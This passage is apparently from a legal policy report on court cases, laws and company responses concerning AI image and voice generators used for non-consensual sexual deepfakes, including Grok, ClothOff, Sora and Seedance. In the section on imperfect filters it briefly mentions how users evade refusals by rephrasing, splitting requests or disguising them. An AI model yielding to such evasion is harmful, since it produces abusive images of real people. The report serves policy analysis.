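A British case will test whether a court will order an AI provider to protect one person from its image generator. Jess Asato, a Labour member of Parliament, sued xAI in the High Court in London in June 2026 over sexualised images of her that users made with Grok after she criticised Musk and the chatbot. Her claim rests on misuse of private information and data protection law, and she seeks damages. Stanciuc (2026), in *UK MP asks High Court to force xAI to stop Grok*, reports that she also wants an order for "effective and permanent technical measures" to prevent more such images.

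An order limited to Asato could be harder to obey than the Dutch one. To recognise her in uploaded photographs, xAI might need to store a numerical description of her face and compare every photograph with it, whereas a filter that blocks the undressing of any real person can work without identifying anyone.

### Minnesota's nudify law

Legislators can impose the same duty on every provider at once. Minnesota did so with a law that took effect on 1 August 2026. Nieuws.nl's *Rechter handhaaft verbod AI-naaktbeelden in Minnesota* (2026) describes it as the first of its kind in the United States. TechSpot describes it as a ban on apps and websites that let users generate sexualised images of people without their consent, but Techdirt's *Judge To xAI* (2026) says the law is not limited to images made without consent. Techdirt puts the penalty at $500,000 for each "access, download, or use".

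The law covers general-purpose generators such as Grok as well as sites built for undressing people, so xAI has to make sure that nobody can use Grok that way. xAI complained of "strict liability and no safe harbor", meaning that a company with good filters would have no defence if one request got through. It said it would have to restrict Grok's image editing. When the law took effect, Mike Masnick of Techdirt could find no announcement that it had done so.

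xAI, now called SpaceXAI, challenged the law in federal court. Stan (2026), in *xAI sues Minnesota over the first US ‘nudify’ ban*, reports its argument that the First Amendment, which protects free speech, also protects the tools. The company applied for an emergency order on 29 July, nearly three months after the governor had signed the law and three days before it took effect. Judge Donovan Frank refused, because such a delay suggested that the harm was not immediate.

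On 4 September, Frank also declined to block the law while the case continues. Raw Story's *Elon Musk suffers setback in crusade to take on law* (2026) reports that the judge again relied on the delay, and thought the court could address any harm to the company later if the law proved unconstitutional. Frank referred to the "undisputed harm" of the technology and found that the balance of interests strongly favoured the state. The US Justice Department had largely supported the company's free-speech arguments. Frank has not yet ruled on those arguments, so the law is in force but could still be struck down.

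### The EU ban

On the day of the Amsterdam judgment, the European Parliament voted 569 to 45 for a ban on AI services that undress people without consent (The Brussels Times, *Court bans Grok from publishing deepfake nudes without consent*, 2026). The ban is now part of the EU's AI Act and has applied since 2 December 2026 (European Commission, *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying*, 2026).

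*New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026) quotes the ban, which prohibits placing on the market, putting into service or using an AI system that generates or manipulates realistic material showing an identifiable person's intimate parts, or showing the person in sexually explicit activities. The ban does not apply if the person has given freely given, specific, informed, unambiguous and explicit consent "for that generation or manipulation". A second provision bans systems that generate child sexual abuse material. The maximum fine is €35 million or, for companies with worldwide annual turnover above €500 million, 7 per cent of that turnover.

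The text covers audio as well as pictures, so the ban would apply to a cloned voice in a fabricated sexual recording, but not to the clone of Holt's voice used to sell supplements.

The ban seems to be milder in practice than its literal wording, which would cover any generator that ever produced one such image. According to Kitson's *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect* (2026), providers may not put a system on the EU market unless it has adequate technical safeguards, such as safe prompt design or abuse detection. A general-purpose generator can therefore stay on the market if its safeguards are good enough, but a nudify tool can't, because safeguards would disable its only function. It is not yet clear exactly what counts as adequate. The Commission has published draft guidelines and is accepting comments until 8 January 2027, according to Techkoll's *EU förbjuder AI-appar som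 skapar sexuella bilder utan samtycke från i dag* (2026).

Some critics doubt that Europe needed a new prohibition. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, points out that X has filed three annual risk reports under the Digital Services Act, none of which assessed Grok. One classified the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item". Vergnolle argues that X had to assess Grok because it is either part of X or a related system, and that the Commission should use its investigation to make this clear.

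The Commission opened that investigation on 26 January 2026, and more than ten months later Vergnolle was still waiting for consequences. The Amsterdam judge, by contrast, ruled 35 days after Offlimits applied. This supports Vergnolle's point that enforcement matters more than the number of rules. But the judge had to work out a lot under existing law, including which legal ground covered fictional children. The new ban settles such questions in advance for the whole Union.

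### Filters that sometimes fail

xAI's strongest objection is that no filter can stop everything. Users rephrase a refused request, split it into harmless steps or disguise it as something else. A company that must prevent every unlawful image may therefore break the order however hard it tries.

The Amsterdam judge replied that if the companies had made such images impossible, as they claimed, they would not owe any penalty. This was fair to companies that had claimed certainty, but it does not address a provider that admits its filter is imperfect. Suppose people make 100 attempts a day to undress somebody living in the Netherlands, and the filter stops 99.9 per cent of them. About one image would get through every ten days, and each would cost the provider €100,000 if Offlimits found out. In Minnesota, each image could cost $500,000.

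The Amsterdam penalty is the same whether a filter lets through one image a day or 10,000, so a company that has already failed that day saves nothing by preventing the next image. The Minnesota penalty applies to every use, which gives the company a reason to keep improving a poor filter but could ruin a small provider after a brief lapse.

Under the Dutch order, a company can ask the court to lift or reduce the penalty if obeying proves impossible. It can also stop filtering individual requests and block the whole category, for instance by refusing to change the clothing of any real person in an uploaded photograph. No company has a right to offer a function that it cannot make safe, and xAI operated without this one until the end of December 2025. The EU's requirement of adequate safeguards is easier to meet, but applying it again means deciding what a careful company would have done.

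The objection has more force for open-weight models, because the reasoning in paragraph 4.21 depends on the provider's control of the function. A court can order the developer of such a model to stop distributing it, but not to disable a function in copies running on other people's computers.

### Lawful images that disappear

Removing a whole category of images also removes ones that nobody objects to. A swimwear shop may want to show its products on a model who has agreed, and an artist may want to work from photographs of himself. Masnick's main complaint about the Minnesota law is that it could make a company liable when someone edits their own photograph in a way they endorse.

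Masnick also thinks the legislature ignored good advice. In 2020 Minnesota's Supreme Court upheld a state law against sharing private sexual images. The law restricted protected speech, but the court found it narrow enough because it punished only people who intentionally shared images of someone who had not consented and had a reasonable expectation of privacy. A nudify law with similar limits would be easier to defend. The American Civil Liberties Union of Minnesota supported an earlier form of the bill in February 2026 but opposed the final version. The group accepts that victims need a remedy but believes the First Amendment protects creating the technology.

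The objection had little force in Amsterdam. The order covers only people who have not expressly consented. The companies told the judge that they wanted to prevent the same images and that their terms of service prohibited them, so they had little basis for objecting to the order.

The EU text also makes an exception for consent, but most providers cannot verify consent and will probably refuse all such requests. A specialised service could compare a live picture of the customer with the uploaded photograph, much as a voice service could check who is speaking. Adults could then edit pictures of themselves. A service with few customers who want this would lose little by not offering it.

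The loss would be greater if legislators extended this approach to all synthetic likenesses. A ban on realistic images of real people made without their consent would stop Christopher Kohls from making his parody of Kamala Harris. The existing bans avoid most of this problem because they cover only nudity and sex. The word "realistic" in the EU text also allows for crude cartoons of politicians.

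### One country's court and the rest of the world

The Amsterdam order protects people who live in the Netherlands, but a photograph does not show where the person lives. Offlimits (2026) concludes that because Grok does not check this, xAI may no longer offer the function anywhere. Karlijn Han, one of its lawyers, told Jahangir the same. The judge did not order a worldwide ban, but the lawyers are right about the practical effect. If a user in Brazil uploads a picture of a woman who lives in Utrecht and Grok undresses her in it, xAI breaks the order.

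In *Glawischnig-Piesczek*, the EU Court of Justice held that EU law does not prevent a national court from giving a removal order worldwide effect, as long as the court respects international law. The Amsterdam judge justified the order's reach by saying that a Dutch resident suffers the harm at home, and refused to go further where that reason did not apply, as with fictional children and X Corp.

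The companies had weakened this objection themselves by saying that their January safeguards already applied worldwide. A provider that wants to keep the function in other countries could ask users to show where the person in the picture lives, but if it can do that, it could just as easily ask for her consent.

The Dutch judge's reasoning about where harm occurs is more worrying than the result in this case, because it does not rule out similar orders against political speech. A court in a country that punishes insults to its president could order a provider to stop generating satirical pictures of him, on the ground that he lives there and suffers the harm there. A provider that kept offering such pictures to users abroad would then be in the same position as xAI. The two orders would differ in what they forbid, and courts elsewhere may refuse to enforce a foreign order that restricts political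 speech.

Otto Volgenant, another of Offlimits' lawyers, answers that no country permits undressing people without their explicit consent. That is close to true of the act, but American lawyers still disagree about whether a state can ban the tool. If Frank finds that Minnesota's law violates the First Amendment, Minnesota could not enforce its ban against Grok, while the Amsterdam order would still give xAI a reason to keep the function switched off there.

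## Who can be found and made to pay

The Amsterdam order will cost xAI money only if Offlimits catches the company breaking it and then collects the penalty. Similarly, whichever of the five views a court adopts, a victim may be right that the user or the provider is responsible and still recover nothing, because she cannot find that party or because it has no assets. Defendants who expect to avoid paying have little reason to change their behavior.

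### A New Jersey student and ClothOff

A student in New Jersey says that in 2023 a classmate used ClothOff, a nudify tool, on an Instagram photograph of her. She first sued users of the tool, mainly to learn what had happened and which pictures they had used. She could find these defendants, but the seriousness of her claims, which rested partly on federal child pornography statutes, gave them a reason to stay silent. Her lawyer, Shane Vogt, told Indicator, a publication about digital deception, that people invoked their Fifth Amendment right against self-incrimination, and that it was then extremely difficult to get information from anyone.

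In October 2025 she sued the service itself in federal court in New Jersey, with help from a clinic at Yale Law School. The defendants are AI/Robotics Venture Strategy 3 Ltd., a company registered in the British Virgin Islands, and the siblings Alaiksandr Babichau and Dasha Babicheva, who apparently live in Minsk. The radio station New Jersey 101.5 reported in 2026 that the family wants the court to take the site offline and have its content deleted. TechCrunch's *A New Jersey lawsuit shows how hard it is to fight* reports that even finding the defendants has been difficult.

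An American claimant must formally deliver the court papers to each defendant before the case can proceed. If the defendants ignore the papers, the judge can rule without them, but the claimant must then persuade a court in a country where the defendants have assets to enforce the judgment. As of early December 2026, the case had no reported ruling.

ClothOff had more than 3 million users in November 2024. X, Discord, Google and YouTube have banned it, and both major app stores have removed it, but people could still use it on the web and through a Telegram bot. Its operators said in a statement that making sexual images of children with the service was "technically impossible" and that they block attempts to alter pictures of people who have not consented. xAI made a similar claim in Amsterdam, and because it had sent lawyers to the hearing, the judge could compare the claim with a test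 result.

Victims who cannot reach the maker of the tool may look for a defendant nearby. Law360's *Pa. School, AI Cos. Sued Over Deepfakes Of Female Students* describes a suit that more than a dozen parents and their daughters brought in June 2026 over sexual images of at least 59 girls at a private school in Pennsylvania. They sued several AI companies they could not name, and the school, which they accuse of standing by. Even if they win against the school, the company that made the images may pay nothing. Three Arizona women could name more of their defendants when they sued several men and companies in state court in January over explicit videos made from their Instagram posts, according to Axios' *Arizona women's deepfake lawsuit targets AI porn industry* (2026).

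### San Francisco's suit against nudify sites

A victim who wants to sue a nudify site first has to show that her image came from it. Yvonne Meré, San Francisco's chief deputy city attorney, said in the Los Angeles Times' *AI-powered deepfake nude websites are targeted by San Francisco city attorney's lawsuit* (2024) that the images carry no identifying marks that lead back to a website.

In August 2024 San Francisco's city attorney, David Chiu, sued the owners of 16 of the most-visited nudify sites on behalf of the people of California. He relied on state and federal laws against deepfake pornography and on the state's Unfair Competition Law. He could build the case on what the sites offered to the public, without tracing any one victim's picture.

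The first result came on 30 May 2025, when the San Francisco Superior Court approved a settlement with Briver LLC, which allegedly ran two of the sites. San Francisco City Attorney's *City Attorney shuts down 10 websites that create nonconsensual deepfake pornography* (2025) reports that Briver agreed to pay the city $100,000 in civil penalties and accepted a permanent injunction against running such sites. The defendants' sites together had hundreds of millions of visits in a year, but the statement does not give Briver's share or its income, so the penalty may have been less than the two sites earned.

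The suit had grown to cover 22 sites by February 2026, when Chiu gave an update on it in *San Francisco's city attorney sued the operators of 22 AI nudifiers* (Mantzarlis, 2026). The city had served eight defendants, two of whom, Briver and Richard Tang, had settled. Chiu expected default judgments, which courts grant when a defendant does not respond, against at least Itai Tech, Defirex and CodeBionic Labs. The city was still trying to serve Gaofan Xu. Eleven sites had shut down, at least in California, so up to half may still have been running there eighteen months after the suit began.

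Some closures did not depend on the owners, because certain domain registrars and registries, the companies that sell and administer web addresses, agreed to help take sites down. A registrar is usually easy to find and has no stake in any one site. But an owner who loses an address can register another, and in March 2025 the city had to amend its complaint to add more sites that the defendants were running.

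On 16 July 2026 Chiu, San Francisco's city attorney, sent cease-and-desist letters to two companies that are easy to find, demanding that Apple remove eight apps and Google five, according to TechSpot's *San Francisco warns Apple and Google to stop profiting* (2026). Tate (2026) covers the same 13 apps in *Apple and Google ordered by San Francisco attorney to take action*, but despite that title, the letters were only demands, and no court had ordered anything. If Chiu sued, both companies would probably raise Section 230 as a defense, since other people had made the apps.

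### xAI's claim against Terry Harwood

Providers of hosted generators can usually find their users more easily than victims can. On 14 July 2026, xAI sued a Grok user, Terry Harwood of South Carolina, in a federal court in Texas. Police had arrested him in February on charges of sexually exploiting minors. xAI alleges that he breached its terms of service by uploading ordinary photographs of adults and minors to Grok and trying to turn them into sexually explicit images. The suit is understood to be the first by an AI company against a user over its own system's output (Stanciuc, 2026, *xAI's first lawsuit against a user tests who is responsible*). xAI is asking for an unspecified sum and an order permanently barring him from Grok. No ruling had been reported by early December.

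*Musk's xAI sues Grok user over sexualized 'deepfakes'* (Brittain, 2026) quotes the complaint, in which xAI says that in 2026 it had suspended 52,222 accounts and made 73,604 reports to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, the American clearing house for reports of child sexual exploitation. xAI says these led to at least 244 arrests, or about one for every 300 reports. That ratio understates the value of the reports, because several can concern one person and police investigations take months. The figures show that a hosted provider can detect and report abusive users in large numbers.

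Records help only if the company shares them. Techdirt quotes a lawsuit in which a claimant from Wyoming says her stepfather used Grok to make thousands of abusive images of her. She alleges that xAI reported only the original photograph in February and did not respond when police asked for the generated images and IP address information that would have helped identify him. No court has tested this allegation.

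The suit against Harwood relies on an indemnity clause, in which the user promises to cover losses that his use of the service causes the company. Suppose a court orders xAI to pay a victim $100,000. After paying her, xAI can claim the same amount from the user, but if he has only $5,000, xAI bears at least $95,000 of the loss, plus the cost of suing him. The victim never agreed to the terms, so the clause does not reduce what she can claim from xAI.

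The clause therefore matters most to xAI if its main defence fails. If courts accept the defence that Grok is only a tool and the user alone is responsible, xAI will owe the victims nothing and will need to recover only its legal costs. But if they hold xAI liable for its own negligence, the clause may not cover the loss. In 1987 the Supreme Court of Texas held that a contract shifts the cost of a company's own negligence to someone else only if it says so expressly, and a Texas judge would probably apply that rule if Texas law governs the terms.

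A man facing prison is unlikely to reimburse a provider, but some users can pay. In Mara Holt's case, the provider could recover the full value of an indemnity from the supplement company, especially if the company was insured, but might recover only a month's income from the freelancer. A provider can therefore pass on much of its liability if it sells mainly to businesses, but not if it serves anonymous members of the public.

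Mike Masnick, who normally argues that users should answer for what they do online, criticises the suit on Techdirt because xAI is suing Harwood for using Grok in a way that the company had made possible. Moon (2026), in *xAI sues Grok user for generating nonconsensual sexualized deepfakes*, reports that Harwood used two accounts between 8 December 2025 and 18 February 2026, about four weeks after the companies say stronger safeguards took effect worldwide. If Grok was still producing such images for him in February, a victim could cite xAI's own complaint as evidence that the safeguards had failed. The case is xAI's second attempt to use its terms in court, after it sued Ashley St. Clair under them in the dispute over where she could sue.

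### How mock jurors divide the fault

Collecting damages would be easier if juries assigned part of the fault to the provider, which usually has more money than the user. The experiment by Nguyen and colleagues gives some idea of what juries might do. The researchers registered their plan in advance, and each of the 199 participants judged two of four invented cases: the fake kidnapping, a harmful weight-loss plan, a leaked book manuscript and an AI system that deleted a shop's business records.

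Each participant divided the fault three times: first with the option of blaming the AI system, then without it, and finally after learning a legal rule for sharing the loss, when an on-screen calculator showed what their percentages would mean in dollars. Of the 190 participants who passed an attention check, 69 (36 per cent) blamed the system in the first round in at least one of their two cases.

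Whether blame moved away from the provider depends on the starting point. One participant assigned 10 per cent of the blame to the victim, 40 to the provider, 35 to the user and 15 to the AI system. If the provider should answer for its own system, it takes on the system's 15 points, and the new division is 10 for the victim, 55 for the provider and 35 for the user. If the system's share should be dropped, the other shares grow in proportion, to about 12, 47 and 41. The participant chose 25, 30 and 45, which gave the provider less blame, and the victim more, than either method would.

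By the first standard, 71 of the 97 verdicts that had blamed the AI system (73 per cent) moved some of that blame to the victim or the user: 23 to the victim alone, 31 to the user alone and 17 to both. By the second standard, which is easier on providers, 26 of 95 did so (27 per cent). The first figure is right only for a reader who already thinks a provider should answer for whatever its system does.

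In the kidnapping case, a fan uses a generative AI service and older voice-cloning programs to make recordings in which an influencer seems to say she has been kidnapped. The fan posts the recordings on a forum, and an unknown fraudster plays one to the influencer's husband, who sends $100,000 without phoning her. The police cannot tell which recording the fraudster used. The couple sue the fan and the AI provider.

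The researchers wrote the case so that the facts pointed to 20 per cent fault for the couple, 80 for the fan and none for the provider, and the average answers came close to that. In one part of the experiment, 44 of 52 verdicts gave the provider zero. These results are little evidence of how jurors would treat a company whose tool had certainly made the clone, because participants read that nobody could show the provider's tool had done so. But real claimants may face the same gap in the evidence, as Meré's remark about unmarked images suggests.

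Under the intended percentages, the couple could recover $80,000, all of it from the fan. In a state that applies contributory negligence, they would recover nothing because they bear some fault. Joint and several liability would not help them if the fan had no money, since it applies only to defendants with a share of the fault.

Nguyen and colleagues propose that companies and users be jointly and severally liable when they deploy or use generative AI without reasonable care and together cause a loss that a court cannot divide between them. Suppose a victim loses $100,000, a jury assigns 10 per cent of the fault to her, 20 per cent to the provider and 70 per cent to the user, and the user has no money. She would receive $20,000 from the provider under proportionate liability and $90,000 under the proposal.

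Companies might fear that jurors who know this rule will invent a little fault for the richest defendant. The last stage of the experiment tested this. After participants learned a rule of this kind, with a threshold at which the money owed suddenly changes, only 10 of 258 verdicts crossed the threshold, compared with 3 of 131 in the comparison group. One participant lowered the victim's fault from 50 to 49 per cent, just enough to save the victim's claim, and otherwise kept the same reasoning. Across the four rules, the share of verdicts on the side that favoured the victim rose by 3.9 percentage points, with a margin of error from 0.3 to 7.6. The effect seems small, but there were too few crossings to show whether one rule tempts jurors more than another.

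The sample is also narrow, because all participants had at least a bachelor's degree and many real jurors do not. The researchers withheld whether the parties in the four cases could pay, because American courts generally treat this as irrelevant to fault. But the practice questions before the last stage described a wealthy provider and a user with no money, and a real juror can guess that a technology company is richer than a fan.

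The proposal has precedents in Nevada and Oregon, whose statutes generally use proportionate liability but make exceptions for some environmental harm. The proposal covers only unintentional wrongs, though, so it would not apply to someone who deliberately makes a sexual image of a classmate. For deliberate wrongs, the American Law Institute's restatement of the rules on dividing fault already recommends a similar rule, under which a defendant that negligently failed to protect the victim from a specific deliberate wrong is liable for the wrongdoer's share as well as its own. In states that follow this rule, it might apply to a provider that had ignored repeated warnings about its image editor.

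### The price of a safeguard and the risk of a lawsuit

A company that cares only about money will compare the cost of a safeguard with its expected liability, which is the award multiplied by the chance of being sued and losing. The voice service in the earlier example paid 3 yuan per clone to check the speaker. One clone in 1,000 was misused, and the check prevented half of the misuse. We also assume that the service makes 100,000 clones a year and that each victim has a 2 per cent chance of finding the company, suing it and winning.

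Without the check, there are then 100 victims a year. If each successful claim brings 250,000 yuan, the award in *Yin*, the expected liability is 100 × 0.02 × 250,000 = 500,000 yuan. The check would halve this but cost 300,000 yuan, so the company saves 50,000 yuan a year by not checking. With the smaller awards in the two Ultraman cases, it would save even more.

| Award per successful claim | Liability avoided by the check in a year | Cost of the check in a year | Chance of a successful claim at which the check pays |
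|---|---|---|---|
| 250,000 yuan (*Yin*) | 250,000 yuan | 300,000 yuan | 2.4 per cent |
| 30,000 yuan (Ultraman, Hangzhou) | 30,000 yuan | 300,000 yuan | 20 per cent |
| 10,000 yuan (Ultraman, Guangzhou) | 10,000 yuan | 300,000 yuan | 60 per cent |

Only the awards come from real cases, and neither kind matches exactly. The award in *Yin* was for a voice sold as a commercial product, and the Ultraman awards were for infringing copyright in a character. A real company would also count legal fees, bad publicity and the risk that a judge shuts down the service. Still, the result depends heavily on the chance of a successful claim, which is low when victims cannot tell which service made the clone.

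Courts could make up for a low chance of successful claims with higher awards. If only one victim in fifty wins, each award would have to be fifty times the harm for the company to pay, on average, for all the harm it caused. Ordinary compensation covers only the winner's own harm, and even the tripled damages against Steve Kramer were far below that multiple. A company also cannot pay more than it owns, so its expected liability is the chance of a successful claim multiplied by the award or the company's wealth, whichever is smaller. Lovo estimated its assets at about $245,000, so an award of $5 million would have deterred it no more than an award of $245,000.

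The Amsterdam penalty of €100,000 a day works mainly by raising the chance of getting caught. Offlimits does not need to find a user or a victim, because it can upload a consenting person's photograph to Grok and keep the result. If Grok broke the order every day and Offlimits could prove it on only one day in fifty, the expected penalty would still be about €730,000 a year. If Offlimits tested Grok every week and proved a breach each time, the penalties would total €5.2 million a year. A foundation in Amsterdam could test ClothOff just as easily, but collecting from ClothOff's owners would be harder.

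### The case for suing the manufacturer

Gordon-Tapiero, Kaplan and Parchomovsky (2026) argue in *Deepfake Liability*, an article in the *North Carolina Law Review*, that suing users is unworkable because the people who make deepfakes are extremely hard to identify and typically "judgment proof", meaning they have nothing a court could take. Suits against platforms fail in the United States because of Section 230. That leaves the companies that develop the generators. The article argues that these companies make money from the technology, know about the harm and are best placed to reduce it.

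They propose treating a generator as a product and holding its manufacturer liable for defective design. The defect would be the lack of safeguards against the easy, anonymous and untraceable creation of sexual deepfakes of identifiable people. A manufacturer could fix this by making outputs traceable or by preventing users from generating recognisable people in such images. Victims could claim compensation, and a court could also make the company hand over its profits. The three scholars accept that the theory may not support liability for political deepfakes, where free-speech protection is strong, but they expect safeguards built for sexual images to make some political fakes harder to produce too.

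Traceability addresses the claimants' weakest point. If every output carried a hidden code identifying the service and the account, a victim could learn from the image whom to sue, and her chance of success would rise well above the 2 per cent assumed here. Taking away a company's profits also answers the complaint that Briver may have earned more than it paid. But a court can take profits only from a company that has lost a case, so if victims rarely sue, the company keeps most of the gain.

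The article overstates how hard it is to find users. Cheng knew who had made the pictures of her, the student in New Jersey could name a classmate, and xAI identified Harwood. The article's claim that users cannot pay is stronger. Section 230 protects platforms only in the United States, and German and Chinese courts have held companies responsible for fakes that others had made. The article is also too confident that Section 230 does not protect manufacturers, since the case law so far consists mostly of early rulings like *Bouck*.

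A more serious objection concerns who counts as the manufacturer. The proposal fits xAI well, since one rich company trains Grok, runs it and keeps the records. But for the nudify sites, according to the San Francisco City Attorney, people have taken free open-source image models and trained them further on pornographic images and child sexual abuse material. The developer of the original model may be a well-known company with assets, but someone else added the function that does the harm and could also remove a tracing code. The site's operator is the manufacturer in the sense that matters, and a products liability claim against ClothOff would meet the same obstacles as the claim the student has already brought. Vogt himself thinks product liability is already a ground for suing ClothOff.

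A victim could sue the original developer for releasing a model that others could easily adapt. She would then have to prove that the fake image of her came from an adapted version of that model, but she usually does not know which site made it.

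## Whether rulings change what companies build

The scholars who proposed manufacturer liability expect that a company forced to pay damages for sexual deepfakes would build a generator that prevents them. The example of the voice service that saved money by leaving out a check gives some reason to doubt this, but most of its figures were assumptions. Companies' responses to real lawsuits and rulings are better evidence.

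A new safeguard, a withdrawn function or a closed product is good evidence that court action changed what a company built only if it followed a ruling or a lawsuit and nothing else explains it better. If a voice service loses a case in March and starts checking who is speaking in April, the timing suggests that the judgment caused the change. The timing would be much weaker evidence if the service's card processor had threatened in March to drop it, or if several competitors that nobody had sued introduced the same check that spring.

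A provider that deletes "Warm Female 3" has dealt with Mara Holt's complaint, but it can clone another narrator's voice the same afternoon. Only a change to the cloning function protects people who have not complained.

Comparing dates can also miss a ruling's effect. A company's lawyers may read a judgment against a competitor and recommend a safeguard before anyone sues the company, and outsiders would then see the improvement as voluntary.

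### Grok before and after the Amsterdam order

xAI introduced its main restrictions on Grok in January 2026, two months before the Amsterdam judgment, while journalists were publishing their own tests and politicians in several countries were threatening action. Ashley St. Clair's suit that month may have added to the pressure. But Jane Doe sued three days after the date on which the companies say their strongest safeguards took effect, and the European Commission opened its investigation three days after that.

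The Amsterdam order may matter more for what xAI does next. Without it, the company could quietly restore the function once public interest faded. Doing so now could cost xAI €100,000 a day if Offlimits notices. An order that keeps a safeguard in place produces no visible change, so comparing conduct before and after the ruling would miss this effect.

### Lawsuits that removed one voice

Lawsuits over a single voice have had the clearest effects. In 2021 the voice actor Bev Standing sued TikTok because the app's text-to-speech voice sounded like her. She had made recordings for a text-to-speech product years earlier, and said they were meant only for translating Chinese texts. About two weeks after she sued, TikTok's voice changed, according to *Bev Standing TikTok lawsuit settles text to speech voice*. The company kept the feature but used a different speaker. TikTok never confirmed using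 her recordings, but the lawsuit most likely prompted the change.

Likewise, Companies B and C withdrew the voice in *Yin* before the judgment, and Lovo said it had removed its clones of Lehrman and Sage, though the actors disputed this. None of the companies is known to have stopped offering synthetic voices because of these complaints.

The suit against Eleven Labs, whose software produced the fake Biden recording, provides even less evidence of whether litigation changes what companies build. *Actors Say AI Co. ElevenLabs Cloned Their Voices* (Pappas, 2024) reports that two audiobook narrators sued in a Delaware federal court in August 2024 over "Bella" and "Adam", two voices that customers could use for free. A year later the parties settled after mediation. *Parties in Vacker v. Eleven Labs tell judge they've reached a settlement* (2025), on the blog Chat GPT Is Eating the World, describes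 this as the first settlement among 48 copyright suits against AI companies. The parties were still completing the agreement in September, when a post on the same blog questioned whether any details would become public. The case closed in November.

There are no reports of a new consent check after the settlement. The narrators had objected to two voices in Eleven Labs' own menu, so the company could have satisfied them without changing what customers could upload. Because the case settled, no judge decided whether the company had acted unlawfully, and its competitors had no ruling to follow.

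In March 2025, while the narrators' suit was pending, Eleven Labs partnered with Reality Defender, which makes software for detecting deepfakes, as Biometric Update's *‘Hi mom, it’s me’* reports. Detection can help a bank or a relative recognise a cloned voice, but it does not stop anyone from making one. The Biden calls and the growing publicity about voice fraud explain the partnership at least as well as the suit does.

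### Bryan Cranston and Sora

OpenAI tightened its controls on likenesses after the actor Bryan Cranston complained without suing. When it released its Sora video app in September 2025, its policy required people to opt in before users could copy their voice or likeness. During the invitation-only launch, users still generated videos of Cranston, who took the matter to SAG-AFTRA, the American actors' union.

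On 20 October, OpenAI, Cranston, the union and the talent agencies issued a joint statement, which SAG-AFTRA (2025) published. OpenAI expressed regret and said it had strengthened its guardrails for people who had not opted in. TheWrap's *OpenAI Works With SAG-AFTRA, Agencies on Sora 2 Guardrails* attributes the agreement to alarm in Hollywood, where Cranston was one of the leading critics. The episode took a few weeks, while the narrators' suit against Eleven Labs took more than a year.

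OpenAI had a commercial reason to act quickly, because it wanted to work with the film industry. In December it agreed a deal with Disney to use more than 200 characters. Its lawyers presumably also knew that a famous actor could sue over his likeness in California, where Bette Midler had won her case, but nobody outside the company can tell how much that risk influenced it. *Forgiveness Before Permission* points out that OpenAI had listed "Likeness Misuse and Harmful Deepfakes" as a continuing risk in Sora's system card, the document in which it describes a model's safety testing. The company therefore knew of the danger but strengthened its protections only after a well-known victim complained.

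On 24 March 2026 OpenAI announced that it would close Sora. Liability is a poor explanation for the closure, although deepfakes had attracted criticism throughout the app's short life and OPB's *OpenAI pulls the plug on Sora* (2026) describes an earlier crackdown on videos of public figures. According to Axios' *OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app* (2026), the company wanted to narrow its focus, and Sora was using a lot of scarce computing power. Field (2026), in *OpenAI shuts down Sora video generator*, adds that the app did not earn enough to justify the cost. Downloads had fallen by 45 per cent by January.

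Closing the app also did not help people whose likenesses were already circulating in its videos, so critics complained about the lack of redress.

### ByteDance's limits on real people

Seedance 2.0, a video generator from TikTok's parent company ByteDance, went through several rounds of restrictions in 2026. The dates come mainly from Caixin's *ByteDance Halts Global Rollout of Seedance 2.0 Amid Copyright Dispute* (2026) and The Next Web's *ByteDance adds watermarking and IP guardrails to Seedance 2.0* (2026).

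| Date in 2026 | Pressure on ByteDance | What ByteDance did |
|---|---|---|
| 8–9 February | The model went viral, and a reviewer found that it could imitate his voice | Barred photos and videos of real people as references |
| 12–15 February | Hollywood's trade association and SAG-AFTRA objected, and a Japanese minister announced an inquiry | Said that it would temporarily stop generating realistic faces and protected characters |
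| 26 February to mid-March | The minister confirmed that Japan had asked for changes, and major studios had sent cease-and-desist letters | Paused the global release |
| Late March | Studios and the actors' union were still watching the product | Released it in seven countries, with real faces and protected characters blocked |
| 17 August | The trade association had been negotiating with ByteDance for months | Signed a memorandum on safeguards |

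Pan Tianhong, who founded the technology outlet MediaStorm, uploaded a photograph of his face to ByteDance's Seedance 2.0 model, which generated speech nearly identical to his real voice without a recording of it. TechNode's *ByteDance suspends Seedance 2.0 feature that turns facial photos into personal voices* (2026) reports that the operators of ByteDance's Jimeng app then barred reference material that looked like real people. On Jimeng and on Doubao, another ByteDance app, anyone who wanted a digital avatar now had to film themselves and record their voice first.

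ByteDance stopped uploads of human photos for Seedance 2.0 a day after the model went viral, before its official launch and before Hollywood had complained. ByteDance did not explain the decision, but Trivium China's *ByteDance stops uploads of human photos for seedance 2.0* (2026) describes it as pre-emptive risk control. The Civil Code and the *Yin* judgment gave ByteDance good reason to be cautious, but Pan's test and the fear of regulators would also explain it.

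The threat of litigation probably did more to protect film characters. Disney, Universal and Warner Bros. Discovery had already sued two other generator companies, Midjourney and MiniMax, so ByteDance had reason to take the studios' letters seriously. It promised to strengthen its safeguards for intellectual property and likenesses, according to Screen Daily. The August memorandum concerns film and television properties. *MPA and ByteDance Introduce AI Guardrails to Protect Intellectual Property on TikTok* (Knapp, 2026) reports that the two sides did not disclose specifics, so outsiders cannot check whether ByteDance is complying.

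ByteDance later allowed real people back into Seedance videos, but only after they pass its live verification, according to *Seedance 2.0 Real Human*, the instructions from ComfyUI, a program for using the model. ByteDance's example shows that a provider can keep a useful function and check consent, though providers sometimes argue that they would have to abandon such a function if courts made them responsible for it. The check does not make the model completely safe, since testers still obtained characters that evoked real people.

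### Hongguo's removals

The clean-up at Hongguo, ByteDance's short-drama platform, looks at first like a response to a judgment. On 23 March 2026 the Beijing Internet Court disclosed its ruling for the actress in the 44-episode drama, which held the streaming company and the producer responsible. Two weeks later Hongguo announced that it had dealt with 670 dramas for misusing AI-generated material. In the first quarter it had also removed 1,718 comic-style dramas for breaking its rules, according to the China Daily editorial *AI misusers must face harsher music* (2026). The editorial seems to treat the two figures as separate, which would make the total 2,388, but China Daily (2026) later counted the 670 among the 1,718.

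Hongguo probably removed most of the 1,718 before the court disclosed the ruling, since the quarter ended only eight days later. The broadcasting regulator began a national campaign against improperly altered AI videos in January, and Hongguo found the 670 dramas by reviewing 15,000 works, according to StreamingMeme's *Platforms roll out anti-AI infringement measures*. That page is a machine-written summary and so a weak source, but a campaign that began in January would explain removals throughout the quarter better than a ruling disclosed in late March.

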